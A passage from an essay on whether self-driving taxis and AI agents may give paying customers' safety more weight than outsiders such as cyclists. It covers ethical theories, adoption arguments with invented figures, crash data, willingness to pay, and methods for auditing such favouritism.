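Fletcher's account is a limited guide to what companies may do, because he is mainly concerned with who should be compensated and accepts that society may sometimes need to distribute risk unequally. A company could therefore respond that it will compensate every cyclist it injures. But Fletcher also treats deliberate assault as an especially clear case of one-sided risk, because the attacker targets a particular victim. A harm weight is less personal, but it still directs danger at people because they are outside the car.

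Critics have argued that who could have avoided a risk and who benefits from it matter more than whether the risk is one-sided. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, similarly emphasises sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. These accounts don't help the company much either, because it could avoid the extra risk by changing a number, and the cyclist gets nothing in return for bearing it.

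T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers another way to judge the rule. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The company would therefore have to justify its rule to the cyclist as well as to its passengers. The cyclist has the stronger objection, because swerving endangers her more than braking endangers the passenger, and having paid doesn't make the passenger's injury any worse. If the company told the passenger it would swerve, she may also object that it broke a promise, so the company has a good reason not to tell her that.

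*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on choosing charities, explains that contractualism compares people's claims one at a time instead of adding them together. This can protect outsiders more than weighting everyone's harms equally does. Suppose the taxi is a minibus, and braking gives each of its five passengers a 1 in 1,000 risk.

| | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each passenger | 1 in 1,000 | None |
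| Risk to the cyclist | None | 3 in 1,000 |
| Expected injuries in 10,000 events | 50 | 30 |
| Largest risk to any one person | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

Giving everyone equal weight would make the minibus swerve, because that causes fewer injuries. Comparing people one at a time would make it brake, because nobody on board has as strong an objection as the cyclist. Many people will think 20 extra injuries are too many to accept for the cyclist's sake, and Scanlon's critics have long made this kind of objection. But that disagreement is about whether the number of people injured matters, and neither method gives the passengers extra weight for having bought tickets.

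### What money may buy

During the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union army could pay $300 to avoid serving. Michael Walzer discusses this in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) as an example of a "blocked exchange", something a society shouldn't let people buy. He objects to wealth giving people power in other parts of life, as it did when a poorer man had to face the danger instead, but not to rich people owning more yachts.

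In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel objects to markets on two grounds. A sale may be unfair because the seller is poor or has little real choice, and putting a price on something can corrupt it. The first objection doesn't quite fit the taxi, since the cyclist isn't selling anything and would have more say if she were. The second fits better, because people on a road normally have to watch out for one another regardless of who has paid. Letting a car pass closer to strangers when a premium customer is aboard makes that duty part of the product.

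In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), Debra Satz asks whether a market depends on people who know too little or have no real say, exploits especially vulnerable people, or causes extreme harm to individuals or society. Letting a passenger pay for harm to them to count for more does badly on several of these tests. The cyclist is physically exposed, takes no part in the sale and probably doesn't know about it. Satz also considers the economist Thomas Schelling's example of the *Titanic*, where first-class passengers had much better access to lifeboats than steerage passengers. Selling better cabins seems more acceptable than selling places in lifeboats, at least when everyone is on the same ship.

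The drone subscription seems uncomfortably similar to selling places in a lifeboat. Walzer would probably want rescue to depend on need, as would many people who have no theory about it. But banning the subscription could leave both swimmers without a drone, while the passenger would still have a taxi if harm weights were banned.

The strongest objection to these limits is that people already buy safety in ways that endanger others. A family can choose a heavy SUV, which protects the people inside but tends to do more damage to whoever it hits. Governments allow this, although some tax heavier vehicles more. But people's tolerance of this transfer of danger doesn't show that it is fair. An SUV also differs from a self-driving car that strongly favours its passengers, because its weight doesn't make it steer towards anyone. The extra weight gives an SUV driver a reason to take more care around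 cyclists, whereas the self-driving car would take less.

### Engineers and everyone else

Engineers have had to rank clients and strangers for much longer than AI companies have. The American National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to serve each client as faithful agents, but to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The joint software engineering code of the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society similarly limits service to clients and employers to what is consistent with the public interest.

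Either code would give a programmer good grounds to refuse if her manager asked her to give premium passengers a weight of 4. The codes are less clear about whether the public includes the passengers. Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes about engineering, argues that it includes anyone whose lack of knowledge or time leaves them vulnerable to what an engineer does for a client. That would cover most passengers, so the duty to put the public first would include them too. The codes also bind individuals more than companies, and if one programmer refuses, a manager can often find another.

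Some recent accounts of AI alignment put a similar demand on the system itself. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on his paper with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that requiring an AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, is incomplete when several parties are involved. He adds that neither standard gives enough weight to the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect. Gabriel and Keeling instead propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes, so that it treats people's claims fairly.

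On this account, a company can't defend a harm weight by surveying its subscribers, because the cyclists who would bear the risk had no say. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes efforts to draw up principles with representative samples of society or with the communities that a technology most affects. A company could ask such a group how its cars should drive. A group that included cyclists probably wouldn't choose a weight of 4 for passengers, although it might well accept faster pickups for premium members.

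In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also treats a system as misaligned if it serves one group at another's expense. He counts affected people among the system's possible principals, which is a broader use of the word than in agency law. He doubts that technical design alone can solve the problem, and wants institutions that let affected people contest how a system works.

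Both accounts explain why the cyclist deserves a hearing, but they explain less well what should happen afterwards. A fair process can produce a bad rule, and people who take part in good faith may still disagree about how much a promise should count. The car also needs a setting before they reach agreement. Equal weights are a sensible starting point, because a company that wants to depart from them should have to persuade the people who would be worse off.

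### Three harder cases

Suppose the cyclist caused the danger by riding through a red light. Fletcher notes that courts traditionally denied compensation to a victim who had also created an excessive risk, and many people would think it fair for the cyclist to bear more of the danger. But this reason has nothing to do with payment, since it would apply equally to a premium passenger who caused the emergency by pulling at the steering wheel. The cyclist's fault also may not change what the car should do. In the earlier example, her injury would have to count for less than a third as much as the passenger's before the taxi swerved, which seems a harsh penalty for running a light.

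The case is different if a man is deliberately trying to kill the passenger. She may then use proportionate force to defend herself, and others may use it on her behalf, whether or not she paid for her ride.

A child in the back seat is a harder case because she didn't choose to travel and may not understand the danger, so we can't say she accepted the risks of the journey. Her father has a strong special obligation to her and might try to save her before anyone else. But paying a fare doesn't transfer all of that partiality to the taxi company, and the cyclist may be somebody's child too. The company can require a suitable seat, drive more slowly and refuse to set off until she is buckled in. The burden of these precautions falls mostly on the passengers, who lose time, and the company, which spends money, and a child travelling on a free school pass needs them just as much.

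Finally, suppose the cyclist subscribes to the taxi service. If her plan promises cheap rides, it has no bearing on how the cars treat her when she is cycling. If it promised that the company's taxis would steer towards other cyclists rather than her, she would be paying the company to protect her from its own cars. Unlike the rescue drone, which protects subscribers from the sea, this plan would resemble a protection racket, particularly if the company could sell more subscriptions by making its cars more frightening.

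The passenger might be riding free on a promotional voucher while the cyclist beside the car pays for the company's premium plan. A company that weighted harm by how much each person pays would have to favour the cyclist. Few people who want taxis to protect their passengers would accept that, which suggests that they care about the company's responsibility for whoever is in its car, including a passenger riding free.

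## Would outsiders be safer if AI favoured its customers?

Cyclists might be safer in a city full of self-driving taxis, even if the taxis favour their passengers. If people refuse to use a car that won't protect them first, they will go on driving themselves, and human drivers kill many people outside their own cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, warned that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise casualties could delay their adoption and so cause more deaths than it prevented. This adoption argument is probably the best one for customer-first AI, because it appeals to outsiders' own interests.

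### The argument in numbers

Suppose human-driven cars kill 10 outsiders per billion miles, AI cars that give everyone equal weight kill 1, and AI cars that put their customers first kill 1.2. Suppose also that people would use AI cars for 40% of all miles if the cars gave everyone equal weight, and for 60% if the cars put their customers first. These figures are invented.

| AI cars on sale | Share of miles | Outsiders killed per billion miles |
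|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight | 40% | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 |
| Customer-first | 60% | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 4.72 |

Each customer-first car is 20% more dangerous to outsiders, yet 26% fewer outsiders die. If AI cars drive a share *x* of all miles and kill *k* outsiders per billion miles, the average for all cars is

$$D = 10-(10-k)\,x$$

Replacing human drivers with equal-weight cars saves nine outsiders' lives per billion miles, while replacing them with customer-first cars saves 8.8. If equal-weight cars would drive 40% of all miles, customer-first cars would need to drive just over 41%, about one percentage point more, to save more outsiders overall.

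The argument weakens if favouring customers is more dangerous than this. If adoption rates stayed the same, outsiders would be worse off if customer-first cars killed more than 4 of them per billion miles. If both kinds of car were equally popular, outsiders would always be safer with cars that weighted everyone equally.

### One rule for every seller

If only one company's self-driving cars give customers and outsiders equal weight, it may lose customers to a rival that promises to put them first. If the law required equal weight from every company, buyers who disliked it could not switch to a rival. They could only accept the car, keep driving themselves or travel some other way, so the law should put off fewer people than one company's decision would.

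To match the 4.72 deaths in the example, equal-weight cars would still need about 59% of miles, compared with 60% for customer-first cars. If the equal-weight rule put off more than about one user in 45, outsiders would be worse off, at least for a while.

People who refuse an equal-weight car at first may accept one later, so the rule might only delay adoption. Suppose a city's residents drive a billion miles a year, and the share driven by AI rises steadily from zero to 100%, over 10 years with customer-first cars or 12 under the equal-weight rule. By the end of the twelfth year, human and AI drivers together would have killed about 58 outsiders without the rule and 66 with it. After that, the rule would save one life every five years, so it would take another 38 years to make up for the extra deaths. But if the rule delayed adoption by less than about three months, it would already have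 saved lives overall by the time everyone had switched.

In theory, a regulator could allow customer-first software at the start, then require an update that weighs everyone's safety equally once most people had switched. This would combine quick adoption with safer cars, but early customers would complain that they had paid for protection and lost it. Buyers who expected the update might also hold back, which would slow the adoption the plan was meant to speed up.

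Customers have their own reason to want the rule, since each of them is an outsider to everyone else's car. Suppose two AI cars, each carrying one passenger, meet twice, and each car must choose once between braking, which gives its own passenger a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury, and swerving, which gives the other car's passenger a 3 in 1,000 risk.

| Your risk per 1,000 pairs of encounters | Other car brakes | Other car swerves |
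|---|---|---|
| Your car brakes | 1 | 4 |
| Your car swerves | 0 | 3 |

Suppose you are in one of two AI cars that can each swerve or brake. You are slightly safer if your car swerves, whatever the other car does. But if both swerve, the people in each car face three times the risk they would if both braked. Bonnefon and colleagues call this kind of problem a social dilemma, and a rule that made both cars brake would solve it. The rule would become more useful to passengers as AI cars became more common, while cyclists would benefit from the start.

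The UK government uses a version of the adoption argument in its consultation on self-driving vehicles. It proposes that these vehicles be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and expects that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives. But the consultation also cites a report by DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. Strict rules may therefore attract some customers while putting off others.

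The EU already makes carmakers protect people who don't buy their cars. Since 2005, new models have had to pass tests of how badly the bonnet and bumper would injure a pedestrian. Europeans kept buying cars, but they couldn't avoid the rule forever by driving older ones, whereas people who reject AI cars could perhaps stick with ordinary cars indefinitely.

Outsiders can slow adoption too, because they vote and complain to regulators. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its cars were unsafe and it had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. A company that openly ranked cyclists below its customers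 might win over some nervous passengers but lose its permit after the first serious crash.

### What people say they would buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans between June and November 2015, each with 182 to 451 people. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved.

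People were less keen to buy a car that minimised casualties. In the third survey, respondents imagined riding with somebody else, such as a relative, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government did not regulate the software and 21 if it required cars to minimise casualties. Respondents in the fifth survey didn't much like the idea of such a law either, even when sacrificing people in the car would save ten others.

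That large drop supports the adoption argument. But a rating of 50 for the car that always protects its passengers suggests that many people were wary of self-driving cars for other reasons. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) also points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the casualty-minimising car, and that cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average. The most selfish answers in the surveys may have come from people who wanted to protect a child or partner.

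The Moral Machine study (Awad et al., 2018) was far larger, collecting almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw pairs of crashes and chose which one a self-driving car should cause. *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas* (Mayer, 2022) reports that the three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, younger people over older ones and larger groups over smaller ones. Visitors also slightly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers, and more clearly preferred saving people of high social status over people of low status. The preference for high status might encourage a company to rank people by what they pay.

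It shouldn't, because the website didn't let visitors say that the car should ignore such differences. In a reply published in 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when they added that option, most people wanted the car to treat people equally, whatever their age, gender or social status. The Moral Machine's visitors were also volunteers, many of them young men, and nobody asked them to buy anything.

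In four experiments, Mayer randomly assigned people to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer in an unavoidable crash. Those who imagined being passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the people in the car, and those who imagined being pedestrians were the most willing. But all three groups became more likely to save the larger number as the numbers grew more unequal. In the two experiments that varied the number of passengers, most people favoured the pedestrian when there was one person on each side. This is hard to reconcile with the 23% in the American survey, and suggests that the wording of the question, or the country, strongly affects people's answers.

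People might hide their selfishness in surveys, so Mayer tested for that. Participants imagined being a lone pedestrian whom a car could save only by killing its five passengers. Some were asked directly whether the car should save them. Others saw the statement that it should, next to one about the month they were born in, and said only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two. This hid each person's view, but Mayer could estimate the share who wanted to be saved because she knew roughly how many people are born in each month. About 41% wanted the car to save them when asked directly, and about 40% when asked indirectly. So people probably weren't hiding selfish views about how cars should behave, but the experiment didn't test whether they were honest about what they would buy.

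Behaviour in a simulator supports the same conclusion. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual car and found that they generally spared the largest number of virtual people. The study included the option of self-sacrifice, but participants were in no real danger. Mayer also describes a 2021 study by Liu and Liu, which found that people were more willing to use a car that protected its passengers, with some evidence that they would pay extra for one.

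### What stated choices leave out

*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, because they may not reflect real situations. In Bonnefon and colleagues' scenarios, someone is certain to die. A real buyer would see differences in price, comfort and waiting time, but not the tiny difference in risk.

Suppose human-driven cars kill 8 of their own occupants per billion miles, equal-weight AI cars 1, and customer-first AI cars 0.9. Someone who travels 12,000 miles a year would cut her annual risk of death from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 83,000 by switching to the equal-weight car. The customer-first car would cut it to 1 in 93,000. If she went on driving herself because the equal-weight car wouldn't put her first, she would give up 70 times as much safety as being put first would add.

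People don't always choose cars by making this sort of calculation. One news story about a car that killed its owner to save strangers could influence them more than any table of risks, and Bonnefon and colleagues expected such rare cases to get disproportionate attention. But they also thought the gap in their results reflected how new the issue was and might not last.

Hardly anyone had been in a driverless taxi at the time of the surveys. In September 2026, Waymo completed 1.5 million driverless rides in California, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Waymo doesn't appear to have promised those passengers priority over pedestrians, but they rode anyway. Some may have assumed they had priority. Still, their behaviour is better evidence than survey answers of whether people will use AI cars without such a promise, and it casts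 doubt on the 20-point gap in adoption that the example assumed.

### What drivers buy now

Ordinary car sales show what people do when they spend their own money. In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer used American crash records to compare people in cars of similar weight who were hit by lighter and heavier vehicles. Heavier vehicles were safer for the people inside them, but being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40% to 50%.

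In 2004 Michelle White, another economist, estimated that for every fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others. A taxi with a passenger weight of 4 would accept at most 4 such crashes for each one its passengers avoided. Americans have nevertheless bought more and more SUVs and pickup trucks, which now make up most new vehicle sales.

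Vehicles with tall fronts are particularly dangerous to pedestrians. In 2023 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied almost 18,000 crashes involving pedestrians. Vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with sloping hoods no higher than 30 inches. The economist Justin Tyndall estimated in 2024 that each extra 10 centimetres of front-end height raises a pedestrian's risk of death by 22%, and that limiting the height to 1.25 metres would save about 500 lives a year in the United States.

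These studies give good reason to doubt that competition alone will protect outsiders. It is less clear that buyers insist on being protected at other people's expense. Some people choose a heavy vehicle because they feel safer in it, but others want space for children, a higher seat or the ability to tow a boat. A tall, blunt hood does little for the safety of the people inside the vehicle, so buyers who choose one seem more indifferent to pedestrians than intent on being put ahead of them.

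The difference matters to the adoption argument because equal weights will drive customers away if they demand priority. If they simply don't think about pedestrians, a company or a regulator could protect pedestrians fully without losing many sales. Car sales fit this second explanation at least as well as the first.

An arms race might also explain some of the SUV sales. A father who would be happy with a small car may buy an SUV because everyone around him drives one. As in the example of the two AI cars, he would probably be safer, and no less happy, if everyone drove something lighter.

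### How often would a car have to choose?

The adoption argument also assumes that AI cars are much safer for outsiders than human drivers. Waymo publishes crash figures for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

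| Crashes that injured someone | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

That makes 24 crashes in total instead of about 200, so the hypothetical fall from 10 deaths to 1 is fairly realistic, although the crash figures cover injuries, not deaths, and come from a single company.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides some independent support. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did 4% worse. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates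 by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse.

These results don't prove that AI cars in general are safe. Companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' warning that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped, and Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways. The human drivers in these comparisons also include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a sober, attentive driver who switched to an AI car would improve other people's safety less than the averages suggest.

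People in other vehicles are outsiders too, and they seem to have gained less. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were 95% rarer than for human-driven cars. By Waymo's figures, crashes that set off airbags only in another vehicle were about 56% rarer. Rear-end collisions could explain this gap without favouritism. When a driver runs into the back of a Waymo, the front airbags that go off are usually in the car behind, and these collisions fell much less than most other kinds. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, driverless cars were unlikely to be the vehicle that struck the other or the main contributor to the crash.

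The same data give a rough idea of how often a car has to choose between its passenger and someone outside. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes that injured someone, or one every 1.5 million miles. At 12,000 miles a year, a person would travel for about 125 years before being in one. Nearly half of these were front-to-rear collisions, and a car hit from behind while stopped at a red light has no choice to make. Crashes that injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist happened only once every 11 million miles.

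Driverless cars also often have no passenger to favour. Hubbard reports that this is the case for nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars drive in California. On those miles, Waymo could still favour its own property over a cyclist, but it couldn't claim to be doing so for a customer.

These counts leave out emergencies in which the car responded well and nobody got hurt, as well as everyday choices about how much room to leave a cyclist. But they do suggest that choices between one life and another are very rare, so both sides have less to fear. Favouring passengers in such emergencies would probably kill few outsiders, and refusing to favour them would add so little risk for passengers that they would have hardly any reason to stay away. If the company told customers this, and how much safer they would be than in their own cars, it might not need to offer them priority.

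The adoption argument is much weaker for digital agents. A self-driving car replaces a human driver who might have killed someone. An agent that checks hotel prices only adds to the traffic that websites pay for, and one that grabs restaurant tables doesn't protect other diners. Favouring customers could still help outsiders if the agent replaced something more harmful, such as a careless employee who regularly deleted other people's files. But a company would have to show that its agent was less harmful than what it replaced, as Waymo has tried to do for its cars.

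### What customers would pay for protection

Economists have a different argument for putting customers first. They often measure how much people value something by what they would give up to get it, which they call willingness to pay. If a passenger would pay more to avoid a risk than a cyclist would, moving the risk to the cyclist creates more value than it destroys. On this view, a car that ignored what people would pay would be wasteful, like an electricity company that cut off restaurants and households at random.

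In the earlier example, braking endangers the passenger and swerving endangers the cyclist. Suppose the passenger earns $200,000 a year and would pay $12,000 to avoid her risk, while the cyclist earns $25,000 and would pay $3,000 to avoid hers. Measured by what each would pay, swerving has a net benefit of $9,000, even though it causes three times as many injuries as braking.

If the passenger offered the cyclist $5,000 to take the risk and the cyclist freely agreed, both might be better off. But the car has no time to ask, and the cyclist gets nothing. Many economists would still call the swerve efficient, because a common test requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In Chao and Wilson's electricity market, households gained from priority service only when the company refunded the extra revenue. An uncompensated cyclist has no more reason to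 welcome an efficient swerve than those households would have to welcome priority service without the refund.

The biggest problem is that willingness to pay depends on how much money people have as well as how much they need something. The cyclist's $3,000 is a larger share of her income than the passenger's $12,000 is of his or hers, and she may dread a broken spine just as much. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone with an eighth of the income. If so, her $3,000 is equivalent to $24,000 of the passenger's money, and the car should brake. The UK Treasury's guidance allows officials to adjust for income in this way, and the US Department of Transportation avoids the problem by valuing everybody's life equally. A car that used unadjusted figures would steer towards poorer people, as would one that minimised earnings-based damages.

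It also matters who has to pay. Asking what the cyclist would pay to be left alone assumes that the passenger is entitled to put her at risk unless she pays. Her income limits that amount, but not what she could demand before agreeing to the risk. Studies regularly find that people ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. She might refuse $12,000, and then the swerve would no longer look efficient.

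Defenders of willingness to pay can reply that ignoring it may hurt poor people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that if a rule forces people to buy more safety than they want, they lose money they would rather have spent on food or rent. His argument is mainly about people who pay for the protection they receive, so it is a reasonable objection to making every taxi passenger pay for an expensive new airbag. It doesn't apply to the cyclist, who pays nothing extra when the car gives her injuries equal weight.

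Willingness to pay partly reflects need. A passenger with brittle bones might pay more for a gentle ride because a crash would hurt her more. But the company could let her tell the car about her condition, so that the car counts an injury to her as more severe regardless of her income. The car could do the same for a visibly frail cyclist. A monthly subscription is a much worse guide to need, since most people who pay for Waymo Premier presumably want a taxi to come sooner.

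## How could anyone check whether payment affects whom an agent harms?

A taxi company could promise that a subscription brings a self-driving car sooner but doesn't change how it drives. A cyclist can't check that promise by watching a taxi go past, because she doesn't know who is inside or how much room the car would have left her with a different passenger. An auditor with access to the software has a good chance of finding out, because software, unlike a human driver, can be tested twice in exactly the same situation, with and without a subscriber aboard.

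### Running the same scene twice

The basic method is a paired test. An auditor builds a scene in a simulator, such as a truck stopping suddenly in front of a taxi that has a cyclist beside it. She runs the scene once with a premium passenger and once with a basic one, keeps everything else the same, and records what the taxi does. She repeats this with many other scenes. To test a digital agent, she could give it the same errand from a free account and a premium one, and compare how many queries it sends to a stranger's website.

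In an invented example, she runs 2,000 pairs. The car does the same thing both times in 1,940 of them. Its action changes in the other 60, and 52 of those changes favour the premium passenger. If payment made no difference, each change would be as likely to favour one plan as the other, so about 30 would favour the premium passenger, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{60\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}}\approx 3.9$$

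The result is 22 above that, or more than five standard deviations. A result this favourable to the premium passenger would occur by chance about once in 380 million tests, so the car is almost certainly responding to the subscription.

The test provides much weaker evidence about how many people this would hurt. The auditor chose the scenes, and some of the 52 changes may have barely affected the cyclist's risk. The car could also pass every cyclist ten centimetres closer without ever switching from braking to swerving. The auditor should therefore record the risk to each person as well as the car's action.

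An agent may also behave differently in two identical runs. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) faced this problem in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* when they compared the pages that websites send to AI agents with the pages they send to ordinary browsers. Web pages change constantly, so a comparison that ignored this would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance. The researchers fetched each page several times as the same browser to measure how much it varied on its own. The auditor can likewise run 2,000 pairs with the same passenger both times. If the action changes in 16 of them, then about 16 of her original 60 changes are probably noise, eight in each direction, which leaves about 44 that favour the payer.

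Scenes that closely resemble one another can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personal agents, groups its paired results by situation for this reason. If the 60 changes came from only 15 situations, each with four near-identical versions that always changed the same way, the auditor would have only 15 independent results, 13 of them in the payer's favour. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about once in 270 tests. That is still good evidence, but much weaker than a result expected once in 380 million.

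She also needs enough cases where the passenger's and the cyclist's risks are similar, because a test without them would miss a passenger weight as low as 1.5. A better method is to raise the cyclist's risk gradually until the car stops swerving. If the car stops swerving when the cyclist's risk reaches twice the passenger's with a basic rider aboard, and four times with a premium rider, the weights are 2 and 4.

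Even if a test finds no effect, payment could still change some decisions. If the action never changed in 2,000 pairs, the true rate could still be about 1 in 670, or 1,500 changed decisions in a million similar events. A company could also cheat, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Chen and colleagues checked their own method by planting differences, and it detected 97% of them. An auditor could do the same by secretly giving a copy of the car a known bias toward paying customers.

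### Favouring everyone in the car

A car that gives all its passengers a weight of 4 would pass the subscription test, because it swerves towards the cyclist whether its passenger has a premium or a basic subscription.

To catch this, the auditor has to swap the risks. The cyclist faced three times the passenger's risk in the earlier taxi example, so in the swapped version the passenger faces three times the cyclist's. A car that weighs both people's safety equally protects whoever is in more danger, so it should brake in the original example and swerve in the swapped one.

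| Weights in the software | Change only the passenger's plan | Swap the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | Brakes both times | Brakes, then swerves |
| 4 for every passenger | Swerves both times | Swerves both times |
| 2 for basic passengers, 4 for premium | Brakes for basic, swerves for premium | Changes for basic, swerves both times for premium |

The auditor should estimate the risks herself, in case the company measures its passengers' risk more cautiously than everyone else's. Neither test in the table involves a customer outside the car, so to check whether a taxi would favor a cyclist who subscribes over one who doesn't, she would have to move the subscription from one cyclist's phone to the other's.

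### Proxies for payment

An agent can favour payers without knowing who they are. For example, a company might train its driving software on passengers' ratings. If premium members mostly ride in its larger cars and complain more about delays, the software could learn to drive those cars more aggressively. The type of car would then be a proxy, or stand-in, for payment. A neighbourhood or a long account history could work the same way.

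If 80% of premium riders and 20% of basic riders travel in larger cars, and the software gives passengers a weight of 4 in those cars and 1 in others, premium riders get an average weight of 3.4 and basic riders 1.6. But changing only a rider's subscription would not change that rider's weight, because the software doesn't use subscription status.

The auditor therefore has to change the likely proxies as well, one at a time. Chen and colleagues did this to find out why websites were turning agents away. They kept the same software and network address and changed only the name the visitor gave. Sites refused the visitor 18% to 28% of the time when it gave an AI agent's name, but only 0.5% of the time when it gave a Firefox browser's name, so the name triggered the refusals.

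A heavy van takes longer to stop than a small car, so it may have to drive differently. Before calling a difference between vehicles favouritism, the auditor has to ask whether safety explains it, much as a court applying the undue discrimination test asks whether a difference in treatment is reasonable.

She may also fail to think of the right proxy. Records of real journeys can help, because she can check whether cars passed cyclists more closely when carrying premium riders than when carrying basic riders, even if she doesn't know why. But a difference could arise because premium riders travel on narrower streets. The records are therefore better for finding a suspicious pattern than for explaining it, and she can explain it better with paired tests.

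### Who should choose the weights?

A test also needs a rule to test against. The most permissive proposal would let customers decide how much priority they get. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical dial in a self-driving car with three settings, which are altruistic (other people first), impartial, and egoistic (passengers first). In a more detailed version, the passenger chooses one weight for herself and one for others, which must add up to 1. If she chooses 0.6 for herself and 0.4 for others, her life counts 1.5 times as much as a stranger's.

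Contissa and colleagues' case for the dial is partly legal. A driver who swerves to save her own life may have a defence of necessity in some countries, but a programmer who makes the same choice may not, because his life isn't in danger. They think that letting the passenger choose could restore the defence, and that people would accept self-driving cars more readily if the cars reflected their own moral views.

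The legal argument is doubtful. Contissa and colleagues themselves say that necessity generally requires a present danger, and a passenger who sets the dial before the journey isn't yet in danger. They also recognise that a passenger could choose too selfish a setting. If she valued her life at 99 times a stranger's, the car would hold its course and certainly kill a stranger to avoid a 2% chance of killing her. They would let each country's law limit how selfish the setting can be, and would make the manufacturer liable if the dial allowed an illegal one.

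They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. That would discourage some people, but it would also let passengers pay to endanger strangers, which richer passengers could more easily afford. A taxi company could sell the selfish setting directly to passengers as part of its premium plan.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year for one mandatory setting. As Bracanović summarises their reasoning in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, even people who would prefer an unselfish setting would switch to a selfish one when they saw others taking advantage of them, and more people would die as a result. This is the problem of the two AI cars that both swerve. Gogoll and Müller conclude that only the state can solve it, by requiring every car to minimise harm to everyone affected. Their argument seems even stronger for cyclists, who have no setting to change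 in response.

Bracanović rejects both proposals. He objects to the dial on grounds of consent. A delivery driver agrees to bring his customer a pizza, but he hasn't agreed to let her car run him over to save her. Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting also uses people as mere means, by sacrificing some to save more, and takes an important moral decision away from individuals. He prefers cars with no rule for choosing between lives.

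The objection about individual choice is weak when the choice endangers someone else, because a rule that stops a passenger from putting a cyclist at risk limits her freedom for the cyclist's sake, not for her own good. Having no rule may also be impossible, since even ordinary driving divides risk between a cyclist and other people. But all three positions offer little support to a company that wants to set the weights by subscription. Gogoll and Müller's rule and Bracanović's would both forbid it, and Contissa and colleagues' case for the dial rests on the passenger's moral views, not on what she paid.

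Auditors can check an equal-weight rule fairly well, because the subscription and swapped-risk tests both measure departures from it. But the rule doesn't limit how much danger any one person can be put in. In the earlier minibus example, the vehicle swerved towards a cyclist because it gave everyone equal weight and had five passengers aboard.

A ceiling on the risk to any outsider would deal with that directly. If the limit were 2 in 1,000, the minibus could not choose a swerve with a 3 in 1,000 risk, no matter how many passengers it carried or what they had paid. An auditor could check this without knowing the weights. But a company could still expose cyclists to a risk of 1.9 in 1,000 when carrying premium riders and 0.5 in 1,000 when carrying basic ones, so a ceiling works better with equal weights. The rule would also have to cover emergencies in which every option exceeds the limit,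 as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does.

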